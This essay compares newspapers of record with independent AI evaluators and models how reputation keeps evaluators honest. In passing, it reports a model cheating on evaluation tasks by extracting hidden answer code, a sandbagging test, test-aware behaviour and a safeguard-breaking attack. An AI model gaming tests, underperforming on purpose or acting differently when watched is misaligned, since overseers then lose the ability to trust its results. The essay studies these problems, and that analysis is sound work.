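# Can an independent AI evaluator become a source of record? Authority by reputation in newspapers and in AI evaluation

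## What a source of record is, and who evaluates AI from outside

"Newspaper of record" has two meanings. In law, it means a publication that must carry certain announcements for them to count as made. In ordinary use, it means a paper, such as The New York Times or Le Monde, whose account of events readers, rival editors and historians treat as the one to start from, although no law requires it. According to a description on the bookselling site AbeBooks of Shannon Martin and Kathleen Hansen's 1998 book on the subject, the term appears mostly in works by lawyers, historians and librarians. This roughly matches the two meanings, since lawyers tend to care about the notices and historians about the archive.

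The distinction matters for outside AI evaluators, a much newer kind of institution. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (the "developers" below) build advanced AI models, and the evaluators test those models and publish what they find. For the most part, no law requires anyone to rely on the results. If people do rely on them, it has to be because of the evaluator's reputation, as with a respected newspaper's reports.

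### Official by law, authoritative by reputation

The Gazette, an official source of record, has been Britain's public record since 1665 and now has London, Belfast and Edinburgh editions. Most of its content is statutory notices, especially about insolvencies and the estates of people who have died. Only someone with the authority to create an official record, such as an insolvency practitioner, may place a notice. The publisher checks that authority and may ask for a supporting document such as a court order, but whoever places the notice is responsible for its accuracy. A notice has legal standing because it appears in the Gazette, even though no editor has investigated the company concerned.

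That standing doesn't depend on readers either. The Gazette remained the official record while its print run collapsed. According to The National Archives, which manages the publication, the three editions together printed around 250,000 copies a day before 1996 and 80 in 2018.

American law has mostly used private newspapers for the same job. *Old Principles, New Technology, and the Future of Notice in Newspapers*, a 2010 note in the Hofstra Law Review, traces the practice to a 1789 act of the first Congress that required the Secretary of State to publish new laws in at least three newspapers. According to the note, most people affected by a legal notice will probably never see it, but the law presumes that they have. Lawyers call this constructive notice, and the note describes it as traditionally a legal fiction.

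A paper can gain or lose this status by a vote. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Battle for Public Notices* (2025) describes how two reporters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, left the long-established Argus Leader to found a small paper, The Dakota Scout. State law at the time limited the status to papers that had been in business for a year and charged for their print edition. The Scout's founders wanted to give theirs away, so they lobbied through two legislative sessions until the law changed, and then persuaded the city government to name the Scout its paper of record. The Argus Leader's owner sued and later dropped the case. The city did not vote on whether readers trusted the Argus Leader, though a spokesperson for the paper protested that they did, and may well have been right.

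The other kind of newspaper of record has no formal definition, and nobody can confer the title. People usually use the term for a paper that is accurate and thorough, keeps its owners and the government out of its news judgement, and admits its mistakes. Such a paper can lean left or right. By contrast, a state newspaper such as Russia's Rossiyskaya Gazeta can be fully official and still fail to persuade anyone outside the government to treat its account as the starting point.

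A source has *authority by designation* when people rely on it because a law, a licence or an official decision gives it official status. It has *authority by reputation* when people rely on it because of its past conduct and results, with no legal duty to do so. Designation can bind people who think the source is poor, but it applies only within a jurisdiction, and whoever granted it can take it away. Reputation crosses borders and needs no grant, but it gives the source no recourse when people stop listening. A *source of record*, in the sense that matters for AI, is one whose account others, including rivals and critics, take as the starting point unless they have reason not to. A licence can't make critics treat a source this way.

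### Conduct and time

Three criteria for earning that kind of reliance recur in descriptions of the newspapers that have it, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI testing.

*Editorial independence* is the freedom to choose what to examine, how to examine it and what to publish, without control by owners, funders or the subject. It doesn't rule out all ties to them. A newspaper that sells advertising to companies it reports on is still independent if those companies can't stop a story.

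*Acknowledged error* means that the source publicly corrects what it got wrong, stating both the error and what is right. This takes some organisation as well as honesty. An internal report at The New York Times (2005) recommended a regular system for weighing public attacks on the newsroom's work and deciding which needed a public answer.

The last criterion is a *long track record*, meaning that many of the source's past findings have since been checked and have held up. Age matters less. Many newspapers of record are more than a century old, but Gazeta Wyborcza in Warsaw, which is commonly listed among them, dates only from 1989. A source that has published for fifty years on matters nobody can check doesn't meet the criterion.

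A new organisation can be independent and admit its errors from its first day, if it has the will and the money. A track record takes time, however well the organisation behaves, because its findings have to be tested against later events. AI evaluators have had little time to build one. The earliest model evaluation on the website of METR, one of the best known, dates from March 2023.

### What an evaluator does

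A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. The two often go together. The paper defines an audit as a systematic examination that may involve both and ends in a stated degree of assurance.

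To evaluate OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR chose a test, ran the model on it, interpreted the result and published a report in June 2026 (METR, 2026).

**Choosing the test.** METR used its own collection of software tasks. Each task has a typical duration for a human, so METR reports the result as a length of time, the "time horizon". If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of state bodies, published a guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to write down why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure. Before running the test, they should also check that it measures this rather than a convenient stand-in, that it is still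 hard enough to separate strong models, and that the answers are not already in the models' training data.

A developer has little influence at this step when the evaluator uses its own private tasks, and more when the developer supplies the material. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to break the safeguards on an earlier model, GPT-5.5. The institute's experts found one attack that made the model produce forbidden hacking content across the whole set of malicious requests. Although the result was unfavorable to OpenAI, the company had provided the requests.

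An evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access, so the developer has a lot of influence over the test. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" variant (the name suggests that some of the guardrails were off), access to the model's raw reasoning, and a setup guide for OpenAI's own harness. A harness is the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a long task and recover from mistakes. The choice of harness and the budget can each determine whether an ability shows up at all. OpenAI reports that in one set of hacking exercises that the UK institute ran, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and the scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

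A developer could therefore make a model look weaker or stronger without changing the test, through the version it supplies, the tools it allows or the advice it gives. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own harness, because it says a stripped-down setup would understate what its models can do. That seems right, but it also means that the company being tested has helped set the test conditions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on biological risks, covers what the group calls a "representative launch candidate". The developer is much better placed than the tester to know whether a candidate really represents the product.

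METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, too wide to be very informative. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

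It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. OpenAI therefore supplied part of the evidence, and the threshold came from its own safety policy. None of this makes the conclusion wrong, but it was a judgement. The international guide covers the earlier steps carefully but leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope.

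METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of its report. METR states that this review did not change its conclusions or tone. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight. Evaluators also withhold some information for their own reasons. According to UK AISI's summary of a paper by its Canadian counterpart, evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but may withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or would leak the test into training data.

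Brundage and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that depend on non-public information. An evaluator can avoid most of this influence by waiting until a model is public and testing it without asking anyone, but it then starts after release and sees roughly what any other user could see. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's model evaluations and the developer's role in each. Of the fifteen entries up to September 2026, three are labelled "No company involvement", all for models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

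Some outside work involves no new test of the model. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect, partly because the model might behave differently when it recognises a test. The developer has a different kind of influence on such a review, because the outsider starts from the developer's own argument.

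### Who the evaluators are

Several kinds of organisation do this work, and they don't all stand in the same relation to the law or to the developers.

Specialist research groups test for particular dangers. METR, a nonprofit that lives on donations, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Apollo Research looks for deception, and in one test it led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release, to see whether the model would deliberately do badly. (It did not, though in about half of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test.)

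Benchmark organisations compare many models on a common scale. Epoch AI runs standard tests and tracks trends in the results, while LMArena ranks models by the votes of users who compare pairs of anonymous answers.

State institutes are government bodies with technical staff. The international network behind the 2026 guide has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by the British and American institutes with concrete improvements to its systems. State institutes have authority by designation, but only partly. Brundage and colleagues describe participation in outside assessment, as of December 2025, as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, so official status did not by itself get an institute access to a model.

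Commercial auditors examine AI systems for a fee, on the model of accountancy. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, from the auditing firm BABL AI, sets out the roles in a formal assurance engagement. One is the "engaging party", which commissions the work and may be a regulator, a third party or the company whose system is being examined.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body, gives the developers' account of what outside evaluators are for. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes assessments that confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supply expertise that the developer lacks. The list is reasonable, but it mostly has outsiders helping the developer make its case, and it doesn't mention an outsider concluding that the case fails.

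A government could settle part of the matter by designation, for instance by licensing independent verification organizations to assess AI systems against set criteria. Developers would then have a legal reason to deal with a licensed body whatever they thought of its work. For an evaluator that relies on reputation, the test is whether developers and regulators would accept an unwelcome finding because of who made it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that the model had not crossed OpenAI's most serious threshold, and OpenAI approved the text, but this reveals very little about what would have happened to the opposite conclusion. The more useful cases are those in which a company stands to lose a launch, or a regulator a policy, and has a strong motive to look for a different tester.

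## How newspapers earned and lost the name

Adolph Ochs, a publisher from Tennessee, bought The New York Times out of bankruptcy in 1896, when it was one of the weaker of the city's many newspapers. William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer ran larger, richer papers, which critics called the "yellow press" for their sensationalism. As Media Myth Alert's *Online at BBC News* (2012) recounts, Ochs had to set his paper apart from theirs. He put up an illuminated sign at Madison Square, advertised the motto "All the News That's Fit to Print", and offered $100 to anyone who could improve on it. He also promised to report the news impartially, "without fear or favor".

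Much of what the paper later printed was dull. It ran lists of out-of-town buyers visiting the city's wholesalers, along with property sales and court records. During the First World War it printed governments' diplomatic papers and speeches in full, which won it the first Pulitzer Prize for public service in 1918. Readers could read a foreign minister's speech themselves instead of trusting a reporter's summary.

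### The paper that libraries kept

In 1913 the Times began publishing an index of its contents. Ochs was competing with the New York Sun and thought an index would appeal to librarians and researchers. No other American newspaper published one through the 1930s.

The index also helps to explain the title. The phrase "newspaper of record" was in use before 1927, although the usual story, repeated in The Tufts Daily's *Is the Daily Tufts University's 'newspaper of record'?* (2005), traces it to a contest that year about the value of the Times's index and files. The word-historian Popik (2004), in *Gray Lady/Grey Lady; Paper of Record*, reproduces an advertisement of 26 October 1924 in which the Times gave itself the title, and he notes that people had occasionally used the phrase for other papers before then. Librarians may well have used it first, but the earliest dated use for the Times in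 Popik's list comes from the paper's own publicity.

The advertisement's reasons were that more libraries, banks, chambers of commerce and universities kept the Times than any other American paper, that some subscribers bought it in bound monthly volumes for their files, and that it was the only paper in the country with a complete index. The index had cost more than $150,000 over ten years and gave the date, page and column of over 50,000 items a quarter. The copywriter called it "the master key to all American newspapers", which was fair, because a researcher who found the date of an event there could then look up that day's issue of any other paper.

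None of these reasons is about accuracy or independence. An advertisement is poor evidence of what readers thought, but this one shows that the paper expected librarians and bankers to pay for a complete file they could search. The wider reputation is harder to date. The introduction to Elmer Davis's 1921 history of the paper, written with help from its staff, already refers to the paper's "peculiar position in the esteem of the public", though the Times was again describing itself. By 1959 Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter was calling it the nation's greatest paper of record.

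Being useful for reference can't have been enough. A government gazette also prints documents in full and keeps complete files, but few people would consult one to find out whether a minister had lied. Readers of the Times could find both a minister's speech and reporting the minister might have preferred to keep out of print. To publish such reporting, the editors needed owners who would not interfere.

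### Owners who leave editors alone

Ochs protected his editors by owning the paper himself, and his descendants still control the company. That protection lasts as long as the family wants to maintain it. A family in Manchester gave its paper away instead.

C. P. Scott edited the Manchester Guardian for 57 years and came to own it. He died in January 1932. His son Edward, who had succeeded him as editor, drowned a few months later, leaving Edward's brother John in control of the shares. If John had died too, the tax on his estate might have forced a sale to an outsider. In 1936 John transferred the shares to a group of trustees and gave up any financial benefit from them.

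The Scott Trust protects the editor by restricting its trustees. They take no dividends, so the profits go back into the business. They choose the editor but give only one standing instruction, which is to carry on the paper on the same lines as before. A politician or advertiser who wants to stop a story therefore has no proprietor to appeal to. In the mid-1960s, when the paper was losing money, the chairman of the operating company explored a merger with The Times of London. The editor objected, the chairman of the trust sided with the editor, and the merger never happened.

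By 1936 the Manchester Guardian already had a high reputation, so the trust can only have helped the paper keep it. For decades the trust also relied on profits from the Manchester Evening News, and later from the car-sales business Auto Trader, to cover The Guardian's losses. The sale of a stake in Auto Trader in 2014 left the trust with a large endowment. The arrangement also doesn't protect journalists from the trustees. In December 2024 the trust approved the sale of its Sunday paper, The Observer, to the start-up Tortoise Media, although journalists had gone on strike to stop it.

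The Independent tried to get the same freedom without a rich family or a history. Three journalists who had left The Daily Telegraph, Andreas Whittam Smith, Stephen Glover and Matthew Symonds, launched it in London in October 1986. They raised the money from financial institutions and capped the share any one investor could hold, so the paper had no proprietor. It also showed its independence by refusing to attend the unattributable briefings that Downing Street gave to political reporters, even though missing them put a new paper at a disadvantage.

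At first this worked well. Within about three years The Independent was selling more than 400,000 copies a day, close to the sales of The Times, which was two centuries old. But it then launched a Sunday edition just before a recession, and in 1993 Rupert Murdoch cut the price of The Times to a level The Independent couldn't afford to match. Larger newspaper groups bought into the company, and the founders lost control. By 1998 it belonged to the Irish businessman Tony O'Reilly, whose company sold it in 2010 to the Russian businessman Alexander Lebedev for £1. The last print edition appeared in March 2016, and the paper continues as a website.

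The Independent may never have been a paper of record, and lists of British ones often leave it out. But it showed that a new organisation can be taken seriously within a few years if its conduct is visibly different. It was less successful at keeping its independence, because spreading the shares kept out a proprietor only while the paper could cover its costs. An AI evaluator funded by donations has no proprietor either, and it too has to find someone to cover its losses in a bad year.

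### Two admissions of error

In late April 2003 the San Antonio Express-News complained that a Times reporter, Jayson Blair, had plagiarised its story about a Texas woman whose son had died in Iraq. Blair resigned on 1 May, five days after the complaint, according to RFE/RL (2003). The Times assigned five reporters, two researchers and three editors to investigate his work, and on 11 May it published their findings on its front page and four inside pages.

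The New York Times examined the 73 stories Jayson Blair had written since he began national assignments in October 2002 and found problems in at least 36. Associated Press' *NY Times says former reporter committed journalistic fraud* lists stolen material, invented quotes and lies about where he had been. The Independent reported that he had also falsified his expenses to make it look as though he was travelling when he was at home. A team was retracing all 673 stories from his four years at the paper, according to Mail & Guardian's *New York Times uncovers reporter's lies* (2003).

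The Times's account was extremely detailed, but it was a smaller paper that caught Blair, because it had covered the same story and could compare the two versions. In AI testing, the nearest equivalent is a second evaluator with access to the same model.

The executive editor, Howell Raines, and his deputy resigned in June. A 28-member committee led by Allan Siegal, an assistant managing editor, reviewed how the newsroom worked and put part of the blame on "a climate of isolation, intimidation, favoritism and unrelenting pressure" (quoted in Los Angeles Times' *New York Times to Add Ombudsman to Its Staff*). The new executive editor, Bill Keller, accepted the committee's proposal for a public editor, who would assess the paper's work in its own pages. The Times had always strongly resisted the idea, according to Pew Research Center's *Will the Times Pull the Plug on its Ombudsman?*.

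The committee also wrote that its recommendations should guarantee that no rogue journalist could do the same again. Nieman Reports' *The Siegal Committee Report* called "never again" extravagant words for journalists. It applied normal accident theory, which holds that complex organisations will sometimes fail whatever their safeguards, and that new safeguards can create new ways to fail. The scepticism was reasonable, because the newspaper had already published the coverage that would become its next great embarrassment, and no one had fabricated any of it.

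Daniel Okrent, a former editor of Life magazine, became the first public editor in December 2003, with a term set to end in May 2005. Peterson, in *Preserving Our Readers' Trust*, quotes his explanation that readers would rightly doubt his independence if he were running for re-election.

In April 2004 Okrent rejected the paper's best-known title in a column headlined "Paper of Record? No Way, No Reason, No Thanks". The Times had once printed announcements, texts and appointments so that they would be on file. By 2004 it had stopped, and its editors no longer thought of it as a paper of record in that literal sense. Okrent thought the Times couldn't live up to the title and didn't need it. "Record" suggests something complete and settled, but a daily paper has to choose what to print and gets some of it wrong.

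His objection is strong against the 1924 meaning of the phrase but weaker against the idea of a source whose account others start from, since people can start from an account without thinking it complete. It is also a useful warning, because readers may take the title as a reason not to check. A few months later, Techdirt's *Is The New York Times The Paper Of An Obsolete Record?* (2004) reported the writer Adam Penenberg's more practical complaint that the Times kept its older articles in a paid archive, so they hardly appeared in Google, where people by then looked things up. The index had made the Times the easiest paper to consult, and the paywall was undoing that.

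On 26 May 2004, a month after Okrent's column, the Times published a note from its editors about its reporting on Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction. They wrote that some of it "was not as rigorous as it should have been". The paper had printed doubtful claims without enough qualification or challenge, and the editors wished they had re-examined those claims as new evidence emerged or failed to emerge.

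On 8 September 2002, Judith Miller and Michael Gordon reported on the front page of the New York Times that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for its nuclear programme. According to PBS's *The New York Times WMD Coverage*, the story relied heavily on Bush administration officials, and most weapons experts disputed the claim. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television the same day, saying he wanted to attribute the information to the Times because he did not want to discuss intelligence sources. In effect, the administration was using the newspaper's authority to support its own claim. A developer could do much the same with an AI evaluator by supplying the evidence for a finding and then citing the finding as independent.

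Jonathan Landay, a reporter for a competitor, showed that the Times could have done more checking. According to The American Prospect, he reported in May 2004 that American intelligence experts had discredited one Iraqi defector three days before the Times published an article based on the defector's account.

Critics thought the note said too little and came too late. It ran to 1,145 words on page A10 and did not name Miller, although three of the five articles it singled out carried her byline, according to Younge's *New York Times admits failures in run-up to war*. Two months earlier, Keller had seen no clear case for repudiating the stories. Susan Moeller, a media professor, told PBS that the note was too much like an ordinary correction and did not face the paper's problems with its sources. Tom Rosenstiel, who directed a research project on journalism, replied on the same programme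 that no paper would have published such a note twenty years earlier. Okrent then published a much harsher review, which Columbia Journalism Review's *Okrent Lays Down a Challenge* (2004) called belated but scathing.

The New York Times published a longer account of Blair's inventions than of its flawed Iraq coverage, although the Iraq coverage did more harm. Blair's inventions were little more than "phony descriptions of rural landscapes and patio furniture", according to Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Times' latest misstep is also greatest*, while the Iraq stories misinformed a country deciding whether to go to war. One likely reason is that an editor can expose a dishonest reporter without calling the paper's methods into question. In the Iraq note, the paper had to admit that ordinary reporters and editors, following ordinary practice, had got a very large subject wrong. That kind of admission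 is more valuable to readers, but newspapers usually publish less of it.

The Times kept its standing through both episodes. It did not keep the public editor, and abolished the post in 2017.

### Reputation and accuracy

Neither episode shows how often newspapers are wrong on an ordinary day. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, tried to measure this with a method Mitchell Charnley devised in 1936. Researchers clip local stories from a newspaper, send each one to a source who appears in it, and ask that source to mark the errors.

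*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports the results of Maier's largest American study, which covered 14 papers. Of the sources contacted, 68% replied, and they found at least one factual error, such as a misquotation or a wrong date, in 48% of the stories. The figure ranged from 42% at the best paper to 57% at the worst. When Maier also counted subjective errors, such as missing essential information or sensational treatment, the share of stories with errors rose to 61%. Charnley had found errors in 46% of stories seventy years earlier, so professional training and codes of ethics seem to have made little difference.

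The method is weak because the people judging the errors have a stake in the coverage. Earlier researchers found that sources and reporters often disagree about whether something is an error. Most of the mistakes were small, with an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. But sources should be able to identify some errors reliably, such as a misspelling of their own name, and the error rate would still be high even if a third of the complaints were unfounded.

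The figures for corrections are worse. Maier followed 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors, and the ten papers that ran them had corrected 23, slightly under 2%. The paper with the highest rate corrected 4.2%, according to Jack Shafer's account of the study in Slate. The rates are low partly because few people complain. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier writes that only about one source in ten told the paper about the mistake, and that some feared reprisals or thought it pointless. Complaining rarely helped, as 130 complaints produced four corrections. Most American editors and reporters nevertheless believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

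Even a published correction may not help much. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* describes a study in which only 30% of corrections specified when the error had happened, and very few explained how. Editors also have a reason to avoid publishing corrections. Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) reports that readers who see a correction end up better informed but trust the outlet less.

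Less accurate newspapers were less trusted, but only slightly. In the American data, the correlation between the number of factual errors a source found in a story and the source's rating of the newspaper's credibility was −0.24, so errors account for about 6% of the variation in the ratings. These sources were the people best placed to notice errors because they knew the subject at first hand, whereas most readers have no way to check. Across countries, the relationship ran the other way. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of stories, well above the American figure, yet they rated their papers' credibility at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.1 among American sources. Porlezza and colleagues suggest that Swiss sources may be less willing to overlook a mistake, which is plausible because they also rated the errors as milder.

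The 14 American papers were mostly regional, such as the Miami Herald and The Philadelphia Inquirer, and did not include The New York Times. Maier's work therefore can't settle whether papers of record are more accurate than others. The Times could have supplied some of the evidence itself by sending questionnaires to people in its stories, as several papers already did. An internal committee considered this in 2005 and decided against it. According to the committee's report, the practice risked undercutting reporters and inviting dishonest sources to dispute accurate quotations. The concern was fair, but the decision left readers with no independent estimate of how often the paper was wrong.

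The Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, and the committee put the total for a year at almost 3,200. Shafer took the rise as a sign of rigour, since the paper was inviting complaints by e-mail and through a toll-free number. Two years earlier, however, the committee had found that the Times was harder for readers to reach than any other major American newspaper, and its own test of the e-mail channels had produced "dismal results". Access may have improved by the time Shafer wrote. But more corrections can mean more mistakes or more honesty about the same number of mistakes, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

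Jonathan Stray, who writes about journalism and technology, proposed a solution to this problem that takes little work. A newsroom that publishes 1,000 stories a month could have someone who didn't work on them check two a day, chosen at random. He estimated that this would give the monthly error rate to within about ten percentage points (the usual formula gives closer to twelve). The paper could then publish that rate beside its correction rate. An AI evaluator with a short list of corrections has the same problem as the Times and could use the same solution.

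### Size, elite readers and habit

Given these results, a sceptic could say that the title never had much to do with merit. On this view, the Times became the starting point because it was big, powerful people read it, and libraries that had bought decades of bound volumes weren't going to switch. A good deal of evidence supports this. The 1924 advertisement promoted the paper on the strength of who kept it and did not mention its accuracy. Moeller said the rest of the media followed the Times on Iraq because few other papers could match the breadth and depth of its correspondents. The Times got that story, one of the most important of the decade, wrong and still kept its position.

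Size doesn't explain which newspapers became papers of record. In 1896 Hearst and Pulitzer had far more readers and money than Ochs had at the Times, but their papers are not remembered as papers of record. Elite readership doesn't explain much by itself either, because bankers and librarians could choose among several papers and we still need to explain why they chose the Times. The Times had no prestige in 1896, so full texts and a good index are a better explanation.

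Habit is harder to dismiss, but it can't be all that matters, because some papers have lost standing after a change of control while keeping their titles and history. The Herald in Zimbabwe was an established newspaper of record until Robert Mugabe's party took control of it. In Latvia, Diena's standing weakened after a takeover in 2010, because people doubted whether its new owners were leaving the journalists alone.

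This reply works much better for independence than for accuracy. A takeover is public, and readers can respond to it at once. Errors like those Maier counted are scattered through thousands of stories, and each is visible mainly to the person it concerns. A paper can therefore lose the name quickly by giving up its independence, while ordinary inaccuracy may harm its reputation very little for decades unless someone outside the paper counts the errors.

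## When reputation keeps an evaluator honest, in theory

Most people who find a mistake about themselves in a newspaper never tell the paper, and the paper rarely corrects it. Economists' models of reputation predict something like this. In these models, a seller keeps its quality up because it fears losing future customers, who leave only over faults they find out about.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out the argument for sellers whose promises no court will enforce and whose managers don't value honesty for its own sake. Buyers can't judge the product until they have used it, but they know who made it and tell each other about every bad purchase. A seller who cheats therefore makes an extra profit once and then loses every customer.

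In an ordinary competitive market, the threat of losing customers isn't enough to keep a seller honest. Competition pushes the price down to cost, and a seller who earns nothing above cost loses nothing when customers leave. Sellers stay honest only if they earn a continuing surplus that cheating would end, and the present value of that surplus is larger than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the surplus to "protection money" that customers pay to make the seller keep its word.

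### The honesty condition

An evaluator tempted to write a lenient report is in much the same position. Let G be what it would gain, once, from the lenient report. Let R be what it earns each year from being trusted, over and above what its people and money could earn elsewhere. The discount factor δ is the value today of receiving 1 a year from now, and p is the chance that someone exposes the leniency. Exposure would cost the evaluator R in every later year, and that stream of income is worth δR/(1−δ) today. Honesty therefore pays as long as

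G ≤ p · δR / (1 − δ)

Suppose R is 10 and δ is 0.9, so that the evaluator's future income is worth 90, and suppose a lenient report would bring in 20. If the chance of exposure is 0.5, the expected loss from leniency is 45, so honesty is more profitable. If the chance is 0.1, the expected loss is only 9, which is less than the 20 gained. Only the chance of exposure differs between the two cases, and honesty is more profitable when that chance is above about 22%.

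For a nonprofit, R has to stand for grants, access to unreleased models and influence over what developers do, rather than profit. The condition also leaves out conscience, a large omission, since many people who test AI systems probably chose the work because they care about the answer. But outsiders can't measure conscience. If the condition holds, they have a reason to trust the evaluator without guessing at its motives.

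Klein and Leffler add that sunk costs can serve as collateral. An expensive shop sign is worth nothing to a shop that has lost its customers, so buying one shows that the owner expects to keep them. An AI evaluator's private collection of test tasks is perhaps the nearest equivalent, though the evaluator might recover some of its cost, since a developer might well buy it. Klein and Leffler also count skills as collateral, because people often can't take them elsewhere at full value. This collateral seems much weaker for an AI evaluator, because many of its researchers could probably find jobs at the companies they used to test if it closed.

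Reputation also keeps a firm honest only if the firm may still be in business later. If everyone knows which year will be its last, it has no reason to be honest in that year. Its customers know this and won't pay for quality then, so the firm has nothing to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler note that honesty can survive if the end is uncertain, but the risk of closing still weakens the incentive. If the evaluator above has a one-in-five chance of closing each year for lack of money, δ falls in effect from 0.9 to 0.72, and its future is worth about 26 instead of 90. Even with a 50% chance of exposure, it then expects to lose only 13 by publishing a lenient report that brings in 20. An evaluator that depends on a series of short grants therefore has less reason to protect its reputation than one with an endowment.

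### What honesty costs

Carl Shapiro, then an economist at Princeton, calculated how large the surplus has to be. In Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the price that keeps a seller honest is

price = c + r(c − c₀)

where c is the cost of good work, c₀ is the cost of the worst work the seller can get away with, and r is the interest rate over one period. If a careful evaluation costs 100, a perfunctory one costs 40 and the interest rate is 10%, the careful evaluator has to be able to charge 106.

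The premium is only 6 because buyers in this version always discover the quality one period later. Shapiro then relaxed that assumption. If buyers have only a one-in-ten chance of observing the true quality, the premium rises to 60 and the price has to be 160. If they always find out but take five periods to do so, the price is about 137. So the harder it is to check an evaluator's work, the more its clients or donors have to pay to keep it honest, and they may choose not to pay it.

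Nobody yet has a reason to believe a newcomer does careful work, so in its first period it can charge only 40 for an evaluation that costs 100. At 10% interest, the later premium of 6 a year exactly repays that loss of 60. Shapiro's published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), describes the premium both as a deterrent to cutting quality and as a return on the investment in a reputation. For an AI evaluator, donors usually cover the early loss.

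Shapiro's model also gives a reason to think that designation can support reputation. A legal minimum standard raises c₀, the cost of the worst work a seller can get away with. If a licensing rule meant that even a perfunctory evaluation cost 70, cheating would save only 30 and the premium would fall from 6 to 3. But buyers who wanted cheap work could no longer get it. In AI evaluation, that might mean fewer quick, informal tests.

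### Secrecy and the large client

Secrecy affects p more directly than it affects any other term in the honesty condition. To show that a report was too lenient, someone needs to know what the evaluator knew. Very few people can do that when the evidence is a developer's internal data, or when the developer may remove passages before publication. In those cases, p is as low for an honest evaluator as for a dishonest one, and readers can't tell them apart. A second evaluator with equal access raises p for both.

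Delay similarly weakens the incentive to be honest, even if exposure is fairly likely in the end. In the example with G at 20 and p at 0.5, if the evaluator keeps its income for eight more years before anyone discovers the leniency, its expected loss drops from 45 to about 19. That is less than G, so leniency pays. AI also changes so quickly that few people may care by then whether a 2026 report was right.

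A dominant client increases G. Suppose one client provides a share s of the evaluator's income and would leave for good after a harsh report. Honesty then costs the evaluator that share of all its future income, which has to be counted in G. With that included, most of the terms in the condition cancel, and s has to be smaller than p, even before counting any other temptation. A client that provides 60% of the evaluator's income is too large if the chance of exposure is 50%, and even one that provides 15% is too large if the chance is 10%. Outsiders can rarely estimate the chance of exposure, but an evaluator can publish the share of its income that a client provides.

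Who pays for a report can also affect what it is designed to find out. In *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) argue that ratings paid for by investors reveal as much as possible about the state of the firm, because investors profit from knowing it. Ratings paid for by the firm mix this with signals about how hard its insiders are working, which gives the insiders a stronger reason to work. This can happen without any corruption, and it may even be useful. A developer-funded test of safeguards, for example, could push engineers to improve them. But a regulator who wants to know how dangerous the model is would be reading a report designed partly for another purpose, even if everything in it were true.

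### Spending a good name

The discussion so far has treated reputation as something an evaluator either has or has lost. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) instead treated it as something that grows, and asked whether it could discipline credit rating agencies. Critics blamed the agencies for lax ratings of the securities behind the subprime crisis, and the agencies replied that they would never risk their reputations in that way.

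Mathis and colleagues found that this defence works only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If rating complex products is a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate its ratings.

A rater behaves worst when its reputation is best, because its incentives change as clients come to trust it. While clients are still unsure about the rater, each honest year raises their opinion of it and so brings in more money later. Once nearly everyone trusts it, another honest year adds almost nothing, and a false rating is worth more than ever because people will act on it.

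To support their prediction, Mathis and colleagues report that, other things equal, the three main agencies gave AAA, the top grade, to a rising share of subprime mortgage securities over the preceding eight years. The rise could also have come from raters who honestly shared the optimism of a housing boom, so I'd put more weight on the logic than on the trend.

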